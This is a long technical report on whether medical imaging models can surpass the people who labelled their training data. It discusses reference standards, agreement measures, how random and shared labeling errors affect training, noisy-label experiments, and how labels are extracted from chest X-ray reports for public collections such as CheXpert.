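# Medical imaging models that surpass the people who labelled their training data

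## What it means for a model to surpass its labelers

A medical imaging model is a program that learns from examples to find, grade or outline disease in scans. Each example pairs an image with a label, which is the answer the model should give. The labeler who supplies that answer may be a doctor, a trainee, a technician, a crowd worker, or a program that reads hospital reports. Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a model on brain tumour outlines that technicians had drawn on MRI scans (*Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors*, 2020). Twenty neuroradiologists then scored the model's outlines and the technicians' on 100 further exams, without knowing which were which. The model's outlines averaged 7.31 out of 10, and the technicians' averaged 6.97.

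The gap is small, but it is evidence against the common belief that a model cannot be better than the data it learned from. How strong that evidence is depends on what "better" means. In this study, the model was better than technicians at drawing outlines that matched what a neuroradiologist could see on the scan. Other researchers compare their models with different people, using different measures, and report the result in nearly the same words.

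### Why hospitals train on imperfect labels

Training takes many labelled images, and hospitals can hardly spare the experts best able to label them. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes a worldwide shortage of radiologists, with the volume of images growing faster than the workforce, and calls expert labelling exorbitantly expensive in many cases. So developers mostly get their labels from reports, non-experts, or a single specialist.

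Hospitals already keep a written report with most scans, and a program can turn those reports into labels without anyone looking at the images again. But radiologists tend to write down what matters for the immediate clinical question and leave out borderline findings, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, so a program that extracts every word correctly still misses things the radiologist saw. *Development and multicenter validation of chest X-ray radiography interpretations* did not rely on the reports alone for testing. Two radiologists, with 21 and 31 years of experience, went back to the test images and corrected the extracted labels.

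*Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* considers non-experts because they cost less than experts and there are more of them. Non-experts differ in how much they know about the subject. In pathology, according to *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes*, an open crowd yields more labels, but their quality may be lower, while medical students have some familiarity with the subject and can be vetted to some extent. For *Deep Learning Based Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2021), two non-experts labelled 1,902 heart images, one of them after several months of training in the anatomy, the diseases and the type of scan.

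The remaining option is a single-reader label, which is one person's reading of an image. That reading can be very good. In *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, a study of a childhood liver tumour, one paediatric radiologist with 14 years of experience outlined every tumour in the training scans. The team used three people only for the validation scans, keeping the pixels that at least two of them had marked. A model trained on one person's labels may simply reproduce that person's opinion, a risk that *The problem with the 'truth'* raises for endometriosis.

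### The reference standard and the basic measures

Judging one diagnosis better than another requires a reference standard, the set of answers that an evaluator treats as correct when scoring a model or a reader (a person who interprets the test images for comparison with the model). Many researchers call this "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask them to stop, because the phrase suggests absolute truth where the assigned label may be uncertain. The term came from meteorology, where it meant what an observer saw on the ground as opposed to what a remote instrument detected, so a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray would hardly qualify.

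A reference standard can come from doctors reading the image or from sources outside it. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue viewed under a microscope, follow-up exams, another type of scan, and clinical outcomes such as the time until a tumour returns. The guide also uses "reference standard" for the training labels, but if the same labels are used to train and score a model, the labelers are right by definition and the model can't surpass them.

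Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model or reader classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases classified as healthy. Kulkarni and colleagues work through an example with 100 test scans, 10 of them diseased. The model flags 5 of the 10 diseased scans, a sensitivity of 0.50, and classifies 80 of the 90 healthy scans as healthy, a specificity of 0.89. It is right on 85 of the 100 scans, but a program that always answered "healthy" would be right on 90.

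Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI tools for detecting an inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. It cites a general-purpose model that reached 95% sensitivity in one test but only 13% specificity, because it flagged nearly everything.

Most imaging models produce a score, and the user picks the cut-off above which a scan counts as diseased. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy scans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased scan scores higher in five of the six possible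 pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Kulkarni and colleagues warn that AUC can look too favourable when disease is rare. AUC stays the same as the proportion of healthy patients rises, even though the number of false alarms grows. It is also a poor measure for readers who answer yes or no, because each has only one sensitivity and one specificity. A fair comparison sets the model's cut-off to match the reader on one of the two and then compares the other.

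Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would give:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases on which the two sets agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the share of positive labels in each. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite two specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays independently and disagreed on 22% of the teeth, with a kappa of 0.56. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.50, since (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56. The specialists' agreement was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For diseases with several grades of severity, researchers often prefer quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades. One disagreement by three grades then counts as much as nine disagreements by one grade.

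Agreement among radiologists can be low. For *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six board-certified radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Between two individual radiologists, alpha ranged from 0.18 for lung nodules to 0.51 for fractures and for an enlarged heart. Raw agreement was much higher, above 70% even for findings with an alpha near 0.3, because most images showed no abnormality of a given type and two people who usually answer "no" will usually agree. Many training sets consist of readings like these, each made by a single radiologist.

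### Four different claims

"The model outperformed the experts" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Whose answers the model must beat | Reference standard it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats its actual labelers | The labelers' own, on test images the model has not seen | One that does not rest on those labels |
| The model beats readers of the same rank | Several people with the labelers' level of training who did not label for it | One set by people outside the comparison, ideally more senior |
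| The model beats specialists | Several specialists in that disease | A panel of other specialists, or a test outside the image |
| The model comes closer to the true state of the patient | Any readers, judged on the same patients as the model | An outcome-confirmed standard: biopsy, follow-up or another type of scan |

The brain tumour study supports the claim in the top row. The overlap between the model's outlines and the technicians' was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but overlap does not show which outline is right where the two differ, so the blinded scoring mattered. Blinded scoring does not always favour the model. In *Standardized evaluation of the extent of resection in glioblastoma*, a study of scans taken soon after brain surgery, clinicians who had done none of the labelling scored the model's outlines and the human ones about the same.

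A model that beats its labelers is only weak evidence that models can beat their profession, because the labelers may have worked in a hurry or one of them may have been weak. Testing that broader claim requires new readers, and the design used in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* could do so. Four radiologists and an AI service each looked for 16 types of abnormality on 229 CT exams. Two senior radiologists, who took no part in those readings and saw neither the AI's output nor the readers' reports, set the reference standard. The same design with specialists as the four readers would test a claim about specialists, although four readers are a small sample of any profession.

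If a model is compared with specialists, and a panel of their peers sets the standard from the same images, a specialist is marked wrong whenever she disagrees with the panel, even when a biopsy would have proved her right. Panels also disagree with each other. Duggan and colleagues compared the majority vote of three radiologists with that of three others. Agreement (alpha) on airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, was 0.62 between the panels, up from 0.44 between individuals. For pulmonary edema, fluid in the lungs, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.30. A model could therefore score higher than a specialist on edema by one panel's answers and lower by another's.

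The panel must not know the model's answers, and *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM-AI)*, a reporting guideline, asks authors to state whether it did. Some study designs build the model's output into the reference standard. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, a scan counted as healthy if the radiology report and the software both called it healthy, and people reviewed only the disagreements. If both missed a clot, the scan was therefore counted as correct for both.

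The claim that a model surpasses its labelers at determining a patient's true state is the one patients would care about, and it has the least evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary identified 44 AI studies of tooth-root inflammation. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the model received, so the model's score measured its agreement with a reader. In one more, the methods section didn't make clear where the standard came from.

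One commercial product family has been tested against both kinds of reference standard. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% against three-dimensional cone-beam CT scans that two root-canal specialists had read blind. The two evaluations differ in size (20 X-rays in one, 334 in the other) and in their patients, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the reference standard. Only the CT comparison bears on whether the tooth was diseased, and in it the software was less sensitive than clinicians, who reached 65.3%.

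Alkhattab and Bokhary then calculate what a good score against human readings could hide. In one series of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. Take 100 diseased teeth and a model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity measured against the readers' labels. The readers spot 27 of the teeth, and the model agrees on 90% of those, about 24. They pass the other 73 as healthy, and the model flags 2% of those, between one and two. In total the model finds about 26 of the 100. In symbols:

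Se_true = Se_AI × Se_H + (1 − Sp_AI)(1 − Se_H)

Se_AI and Sp_AI are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the readers, and Se_H is the readers' own sensitivity to disease. The formula assumes that the model responds to the disease only through what the readers recorded. A model that detects some of the lesions readers miss would do better than 26%, and one that is especially likely to miss the same lesions would do slightly worse. Scores against readers cannot show which of these is true of a given model. The outside check is also imperfect, since cone-beam CT found 89% of the confirmed lesions in those cadavers, far more than 27% but not all of them.

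### Random error and shared error

Whether a model can surpass its labelers depends heavily on the type of mistakes they make. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, are mistakes that do not depend on anything visible in the image. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell, 2023) gives fatigue as a typical cause. Shared errors are mistakes that most labelers make on the same recognisable kind of image, such as taking a certain harmless shadow for a tumour.

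Training adjusts a model to predict the labels from features of the image as accurately as it can. Accidental wrong clicks don't depend on what the image shows, so with enough examples they have little effect, and the model learns to give the answer that most labels give for images of that type. But if labelers consistently mistake a harmless shadow for a tumour, the shadow does predict the label "tumour". The model then learns the shadow as part of what a tumour looks like, and more labels from the same people reinforce the mistake.

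Dental X-rays may provide a real example. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite work in which measurements of image texture could distinguish healthy bone from bone where readers saw no lesion on the X-ray but a CT scan showed one. The X-rays therefore contained some trace of the disease, and training on the readers' labels teaches a model to ignore it. A reference panel that missed the same lesions would mark the model correct for missing them too.

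Whether a model learns one labeler's habit can depend on who labels the rest of the data. If ten people share out the labelling at random and one of them always overlooks faint nodules, the other nine people's labels outweigh that habit. If the same person labels everything, the habit is in every label, and the training data doesn't distinguish it from the disease. Single-reader labels have this drawback even when the reader is excellent.

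Hibi and colleagues tested both random and "systematic" label errors. They made the systematic errors by flipping randomly chosen chest X-ray labels in one direction, from healthy to pneumonia or the reverse. Because the choice of images within a class did not depend on how they looked, the experiment does not show what training does with errors that labelers share. Hibi and colleagues expect it to be "near impossible" to correct a bias that all readers hold equally. They recommend using a separate test set from elsewhere to expose it, which helps only if the people who labelled that set do not have the same bias.

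Each practical choice in building these models is an attempt to reduce either random labeling error or error the labelers share, so this report begins with how much random error training removes and how closely it copies shared error. A developer first chooses a source of labels, such as medical reports or non-experts, and decides how to combine several readers' labels for the same image. The developer then sets a reference standard, for example by adjudication, in which experts read independently and then review their disagreements until they settle on one answer, as eye doctors have done for diabetic retinopathy. Next, the developer compares the model with readers, for instance on chest X-rays or on prostate biopsies that pathologists grade by the Gleason system, and checks it against biopsy, follow-up and patient outcomes. Finally, the developer returns to the labels and uses the model's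 disagreements with them to help find the wrong ones.

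## When training cancels labelers' errors and when it copies them

Take a model that sorts scans into diseased and healthy. Among all the scans that look much like a given one, some share p really are diseased. Labelers mark each scan correctly unless they slip, and they slip at a rate e whatever the scan shows. A scan gets the label "diseased" either because it is diseased and the labeler was right, or because it is healthy and the labeler slipped. The share of "diseased" labels, q, is therefore

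q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If labelers mislabel 20% of scans at random, a group of scans that is 90% diseased gets the label "diseased" 74% of the time, and a group that is 10% diseased gets it 26% of the time. The errors move both figures towards 50%, but neither crosses it, because a group that is 50% diseased gets the label 50% of the time whatever the error rate. A model that has accurately learned how often each group gets the label, and answers "diseased" when that figure is above 50%, gives the same answers as a model trained on perfect labels. Groups with more disease also still get the label more often, so the model ranks the scans in the right order and keeps its AUC.

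### What the cancelling depends on

Training cancels labelers' slips only if the slip rate e is below one half. At e = 0.5 the formula gives q = 0.5 for every scan, so the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of the correct answers.

The model also needs enough labels to estimate q. In the example above, the slips shrink the gap between the two groups from 80 percentage points to 48, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) limits how much a model's excess error, meaning its error rate above that of the best possible model, can grow when it is measured against the truth instead of the noisy labels. The excess error against the truth is at most the excess error against the noisy labels divided by 1 − 2e. It can therefore be up to 1.7 times as large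 when e is 0.2, and up to 10 times as large when e is 0.45.

Finally, for labelers' errors to cancel, the model has to learn how often scans of a certain type get each label. A large network can instead memorise the label of every training scan, including the wrong ones.

The guarantee covers only the 0.5 cut-off. Clinics often want a lower one, because missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. To flag every scan with more than a 10% chance of disease, a developer whose labelers err 20% of the time has to set the cut-off on q at 0.26. This adjustment is easy if the error rate is known and constant. Menon and colleagues point out that if the error rate varies from scan to scan, the right cut-off does too.

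If labelers miss disease at a different rate than they raise false alarms, a 0.5 cut-off on the model's output no longer matches a 50% chance of disease. Suppose labelers miss 40% of diseased scans at random and never raise a false alarm. For a scan with probability p of disease, the model learns to predict q = 0.6p, the probability that labelers mark it diseased. Scans with an 80% chance of disease get a q of 0.48, so the model calls them healthy. It still ranks all the scans correctly, so its AUC doesn't reveal the problem.

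### The digit experiment

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested how bad random labels can be before a model stops learning. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits for which the right answers are known. MNIST has ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The team trained a small network on 50,000 of the training images and kept the other 10,000 for tuning.

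The labels were corrupted once, before training began, so the network was trained on the same wrong label each time an image was repeated and could not average the error away. With correct labels, its error rate on the test images was 1.01%. When each label was changed to a random wrong digit with probability 0.5, the test error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

When 80% of the labels are wrong, a network can still learn to recognize digits because the wrong labels are spread over nine other digits. An image of a 7 is labeled "7" 20% of the time and each other digit about 9% of the time, so "7" is still the most common label for images that look like a 7. In a two-class task, the same error rate would teach the network the answers in reverse. With ten digits, the correct label stops being the most common when 90% of the labels are wrong, because all ten labels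 are then equally likely. Guan and colleagues found that the network eventually failed abruptly, but only with extremely unreliable labels.

They also worked out how many noisy labels are worth one clean label. Their rule uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the label tells you about the truth. For K equally common classes and random errors at rate e, it is

I = ln K + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln(e / (K − 1))

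A perfect label on a ten-class task has I = ln 10, or about 2.3. A label that is right 20% of the time has I = 0.044. By the rule, 60,000 such labels are equivalent to 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,148, clean ones. The team needed about 1,000 clean labels to get similar results, so the rule slightly overestimated the value of the noisy labels.

By the same arithmetic, labels with 20% random errors in a two-class task are each worth 0.28 of a clean label, and those with 40% are worth only 0.03. Random error is easy to remove when labels are plentiful and the error rate is moderate. Guan and colleagues add the condition that the teacher's errors must be random, but most of their paper models individual eye doctors, whose errors need not be.

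### A sign that most labelers miss

In this constructed example, some labeling errors are random and others are shared. Ordinary images make up 95% of the total, and labelers err on them at random 20% of the time. The other 5% show a visible sign, S, which always means disease, and labelers miss it 70% of the time. An ideal model, trained on unlimited data, gives each type of image its most common label.

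| Images | Share of all images | Labelers correct | Ideal model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Showing sign S | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 77.5% | 95% |

The model is 17.5 points more accurate than its labelers overall but worse than every one of them on S. Labelers miss S 70% of the time, so images with S are usually labeled "healthy", and the model learns to classify all of them as healthy. Taking the most common label removes the 20% error on ordinary images but raises the error on S from 70% to 100%. If labelers missed S only 40% of the time, the same process would produce a model that never missed it.

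The majority vote of a very large panel of the same labelers would mark the model right on every image with S.

The model's scores are slightly more encouraging than its yes-or-no answers. It gives images with S a score of 0.3, ordinary healthy images 0.2 and ordinary diseased images 0.8. Every diseased image scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1, and a cut-off of 0.25 would catch every case. But the developer has no reason to choose 0.25, because the labels look exactly as they would if only 30% of patients with S were diseased. If labelers missed S 85% of the time, images with S would score 0.15, and any cut-off low enough to catch them would also flag the ordinary healthy images.

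*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a general version of this. When labeling errors depend on the image, in some cases no method that learns only from noisy labels can reduce its excess error below a constant proportional to the average labeling error rate. Doing better requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Menon and colleagues' guarantee depends on one such assumption, that the error rate is below one half on every image. This assumption fails on S, and no one could tell that from the labels.

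### How human errors are distributed

People make many mistakes like the one on S. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), researchers paid crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) trained networks on a version of those labels in which 17–18% were wrong. These networks were up to 6% less accurate than networks trained on labels with computer-generated errors that confused the same classes equally often.

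To find out why, Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks, each time leaving out a random 30% of a chosen set of images. If a network predicts an image's wrong label without having seen that image, it must have learned the mistake from other images. This happened more often with the human errors than with the artificial ones. Many of these images were also close together on a map of visual similarity. One cluster consisted of deer labelled "horse", some of which may have been moose.

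Lim and colleagues also compared artificial errors in tight clusters of similar images with errors placed where a network is least certain. At the same 35% error rate, every training method they tried on CIFAR-10 was 4.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate with the clustered errors.

Medical labels also contain systematic errors. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that errors in outlines of blood vessels vary with the vessel's orientation, area and brightness, all of which a model can detect.

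### Images on which labelers are nearly split

Hard images, on which labelers do only a little better than a coin toss, fall between pure slips and a sign like S. Menon and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect more labeling errors on intrinsically harder images. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the ranking of images doesn't change if errors are most common on the most ambiguous images and become rarer as the answer becomes clearer. The 0.5 cut-off also remains correct if, on each image, errors in both directions are equally likely and their probability is below one half.

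These results assume unlimited data. Suppose labelers are right 55% of the time on some unusual type of shadow. If the training set has 25 such images, there is about a 31% chance that most of their labels are wrong, and the model may well learn the wrong answer. With 1,001 such images, the chance is below one in a thousand. The rarest findings are often the hard ones, so a training set may have too few of the images that need the most labels.

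A small change in the labelers' accuracy can also reverse the result. With plenty of data, the model is always right about those shadows if its labelers are right 55% of the time, and always wrong if they are right 45% of the time. For such images, training the labelers slightly better could help more than collecting many more labels.

### Memorising

When each training image has one label, a network that memorises reproduces that label, right or wrong. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) extends this definition of memorising to images with several labels. If two of an image's three labels are "diseased", a memorising model predicts "diseased" two thirds of the time, even if similar images have quite different labels.

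Networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise odd cases later, so the length of training matters. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, used about 90,000 training images of bowel-cancer tissue in nine classes and gave half of them random wrong labels. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy on clean test images peaked at 93.8% but averaged 52.3% over the last few passes through the data. The network lost most of the gain from cancelling errors because it memorised the wrong labels.

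A developer without clean test labels can't directly identify the best point to stop training. But stopping where accuracy peaked on a separate set of equally noisy labels gave 93.0%, which is nearly as good. Random errors lower the score of every version of the model, but the better version still tends to score higher.

Ma and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the image, giving each mislabelled image the wrong class it most resembled according to a network trained on correct labels. When 20% of labels were wrong in this way, the best accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 94.4% for random errors. When 50% were wrong, it was 76.6%, compared with 93.8%. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over eight classes, the correct label is still much more common (50%) than each wrong one (about 6%). If the errors all fall on one look-alike class, the correct and wrong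 labels are equally common.

Co-teaching, one of the training methods designed to resist memorising, trains two networks side by side. Each passes the other the examples it fits most easily, on the theory that wrong labels are hard to fit. With half the tissue labels wrong at random, it finished at 82.8%, against 52.3% for ordinary training. The theory doesn't hold for shared errors, because a label that follows a consistent visual pattern is easy to fit even when it is wrong. Co-teaching would therefore tend to keep the mistaken labels on S.

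### Random flips on chest X-rays

Medical images are harder to classify than digits, and one experiment seems to contradict the cancelling argument. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues collected 15,783 chest X-rays from two Korean hospitals. A chest radiologist with more than 20 years of experience had checked each X-ray against the patient's nearest CT scan. The researchers then randomly switched between 1% and 32% of the training labels from normal to abnormal or the reverse. Switching only 2% lowered AUC by 0.097, a statistically significant drop.

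Jang and colleagues also flipped labels in equal-sized samples from two large public collections, NIH and CheXpert, whose labels come from programs that read radiology reports. Performance did not drop significantly with either collection until more than 16% of the labels were flipped. They concluded that their network was very sensitive to wrong labels, and that the public collections seemed robust only because they already contained so many. Their radiologist read 200 images from each collection twice and agreed with 65–68% of the NIH labels and 77–81% of the CheXpert labels.

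The public labels are plausibly of low quality, but random flips alone can hardly explain the drop at 2%. By the mutual-information rule, flipping 2% of the labels loses about as much information as discarding 14% of the images, which wouldn't normally lower an AUC by 0.1. The training is a likelier cause. The team trained a single type of network from scratch and made only 20 passes through the data, which they concede was sometimes too few for accuracy to level off. They also call for repeated runs. The drop was larger with 16% of labels flipped (0.197) than with 32% (0.176), which looks like chance variation between runs.

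The public collections are also a flawed comparison because their test labels came from the same programs as their training labels, so a real decline in the model would lower its score only slightly. The CheXpert figures are hard to reconcile, since a drop of 0.048 counts as insignificant at one noise level and a drop of 0.028 as highly significant at another.

### Dental boxes drawn too small, too large or both

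Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, compared consistent and inconsistent labeling errors on dental X-rays. Two dentists had drawn and checked boxes around calculus (hardened plaque). The researchers rescaled every box by the same factor to imitate labelers who share a habit. To imitate labelers who differ, they left a third of the boxes alone, enlarged a third and shrank a third.

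They scored the models by average precision, which rewards finding the calculus without false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the reference box by at least half of the area the two cover together. A model trained on the accurate boxes scored 0.77.

Training on a mix of oversized, undersized and accurate boxes did little harm. The score on accurate test boxes didn't fall significantly until the altered boxes were 30% too large or too small, and then it fell only to 0.76. When every training box was too small, the score dropped significantly once the area was reduced by 20%. The comparison isn't quite even, because a third of the boxes in the mixed set were still accurate.

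When every training box had twice the correct area, the score fell to 0.24. The model had copied the error the boxes shared, though it still located the calculus. A box of double area centred on the right spot overlaps the accurate box by exactly half, which is the pass mark, so a model that copied the error exactly would fail with the slightest misplacement.

The choice of test labels mattered just as much. Models trained on boxes of up to 60 times the correct area did not score significantly worse than the accurate model when the test boxes were enlarged in the same way, and at six times the area they scored significantly better. With mixed sizes, the noisy test boxes instead made the models look worse than they were. Boxes that were all too small lowered the score on both kinds of test. Büttner and colleagues suggest that such boxes show the model too little of the object to learn from.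 They tested one type of model on one task, with images from one clinic.

### Many weak labels against a few clean ones

A developer with only a few expert labels may have a program label thousands more images. Xu, James and Ryu (2026) tested when this helps in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. Their main labeler was BiomedCLIP, a general model trained to match medical pictures with captions, which labelled images using short text descriptions, without training on the task. They then trained a separate model, the student, on a mixture of BiomedCLIP's labels and clean ones.

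On images of lymph-node tissue that may contain breast cancer, BiomedCLIP was wrong 27.2% of the time and had an AUC of 0.84.

| Clean labels | Clean labels only | With 50,000 program labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

With 10 clean labels, the student was barely better than guessing, and adding the program's labels made it much better. From 100 clean labels on, adding them made it worse. The switch from helping to hurting came between 20 and 50 clean labels for photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. "Clean" is a loose description of the chest X-ray labels, because they come from the NIH collection, whose labels Jang and colleagues' radiologist often disagreed with.

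Part of the damage above the crossover comes from giving every label equal weight when training the student. The 5,000 clean labels were mixed with 50,000 program labels, so they made up one eleventh of the total. Giving them more weight might have reduced the damage.

Xu and colleagues compared BiomedCLIP's tissue labels with an equally inaccurate set, made by flipping 27.2% of the correct labels at random. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, while those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels reached 0.84 to 0.85, about level with BiomedCLIP itself. Students far surpassed their labeler only when the errors were random. The gap between the two groups was wider on the skin images, up to 0.195.

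On the chest X-rays, random flips did more harm than BiomedCLIP's errors, by 0.03 to 0.04. The NIH labels cover 15 categories, and most of the findings are rare. If a finding is present in 2 of 100 images, flipping 28% of the labels at random leaves between one and two true "present" labels and adds about 27 false ones. Five thousand labels are too few to average that away. BiomedCLIP gave each image only a general score for looking abnormal, which the researchers copied to all 15 categories. That score is crude, but it still helps identify the images with something wrong.

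The program's labels were worse than chance for one of the 15 categories, "No Finding", because a high score for abnormality is evidence against it. The student's AUC for that category was 0.284, so it usually ranked healthy patients below sick ones. With 50 clean labels, adding program labels raised the average AUC over all categories by 0.091 but lowered the AUC for "No Finding".

Xu and colleagues propose a rule, based on the crossover, that needs only a small set of clean validation labels. The developer trains one student on the clean labels alone and another almost entirely on program labels, and mixes in the program labels only if the second student scores higher. The rule correctly predicted whether the program labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 test settings, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear.

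Making the student bigger did not help in tests on the tissue images with six networks of 8 million to 89 million adjustable parameters. With 50 or fewer clean labels, the networks' best AUCs with the help of program labels were between 0.841 and 0.865 and did not rise steadily with size. According to the paper's analysis, once program labels dominate, any student flexible enough to reproduce the labeler's answers will do so, mistakes included, and extra capacity does not change that. Five of the six networks had already been trained on everyday photographs, which teach a network little about cancer, whereas in weak-to-strong experiments with language models the student may already have learned a good deal about the task.

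## Taking labels from radiology reports

Unlike the program in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which analysed the images, the programs that labelled the largest public chest X-ray collections used only the reports that radiologists wrote for patients' doctors. They converted each report into a list of findings, which became the labels for every image from that exam. Developers of these labels have mostly worked on stopping the programs from misreading reports, but the reports themselves now seem to cause more of the errors.

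### From sentences to labels

CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is both a collection of chest X-rays and the program that labelled them. In the first of three steps, the program searches each report's impression, a short summary of the main findings, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled.

The program then classifies each mention as negative, uncertain or positive, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. The order of the rules matters. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains "exclude", which normally signals that a finding is absent, so the program checks for "cannot exclude" first and marks the mention uncertain. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

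Finally, the program combines the mentions of each finding. If any mention is positive, the finding is labelled positive. If none is positive but at least one is uncertain, it is labelled uncertain. If all the mentions are negative, it is labelled negative. A finding that the radiologist didn't mention is left blank. The published counts of CheXpert's training labels have only three categories, positive, uncertain and negative, which add up to 100%, so blanks were counted as negative.

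Reports in other languages need different labelling rules. In German, "Herz normal groß" ("heart of normal size") rules out an enlarged heart without a negative word. In *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) therefore gave findings separate lists of positive, negative and uncertain phrases. Their program also looks for words like "kein" ("no") within a fixed number of words of each mention of a finding.

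### A short report, worked through

Suppose a radiologist writes this about a patient in intensive care: "Right chest drain unchanged. Heart size stable. No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia. Cannot exclude a small pneumothorax." Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The patient also has a broken rib, which the radiologist described last week and doesn't repeat. A labeler with rules like CheXpert's could produce the following labels.

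| What the radiologist wrote | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right chest drain unchanged | Medical device: present | None |
| Heart size stable | Enlarged heart: uncertain | "Stable" can mean normal or enlarged |
| No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia | Consolidation: absent; pneumonia: present | The program applies "no" only to consolidation |
| Cannot exclude a small pneumothorax | Pneumothorax: uncertain | The label doesn't show how likely it is |
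| Nothing about the rib | Fracture: blank, then absent | The fracture is still visible |

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report with that same sentence, which the CheXpert labeler actually marked as positive for pneumonia. A program that looks for "no" within a few words of "pneumonia" would label the sentence correctly, but it could misread "no change in the large effusion" unless its phrase list covered "no change". The mistake is also hard to correct, because one positive mention outweighs any number of correct negatives elsewhere in the report.

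Reading today's report more accurately cannot fix the labels for the heart and the rib, because the information is in an earlier report, which the program does not have.

### Three public collections

ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that Jang and colleagues sampled, came first. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released the original version in *ChestX-ray8*, with 108,948 X-rays and eight findings. It later grew to 112,120 X-rays and 14 findings. They searched the reports with two existing programs for recognising disease names and merged the results to miss as few diseases as possible. They then removed every negated or uncertain mention, so a possible pneumonia counted as no pneumonia. Reports that mentioned no disease were labelled "Normal".

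Their own reports had no human labels, so they tested the method on reports from another collection that people had annotated. Its precision, the share of its positive labels that were right, was 0.90, and its recall (sensitivity) was 0.91. Both figures measure agreement with the text of the reports, without anyone looking at the X-rays.

CheXpert contains 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, and it keeps uncertain mentions as a separate label. Uncertain labels are common. For pneumonia, 15,658 studies are labeled uncertain and only 4,576 positive. Irvin and colleagues scored CheXpert's labeler on 1,000 reports using F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The average F1 across labels was 0.95 for detecting mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty.

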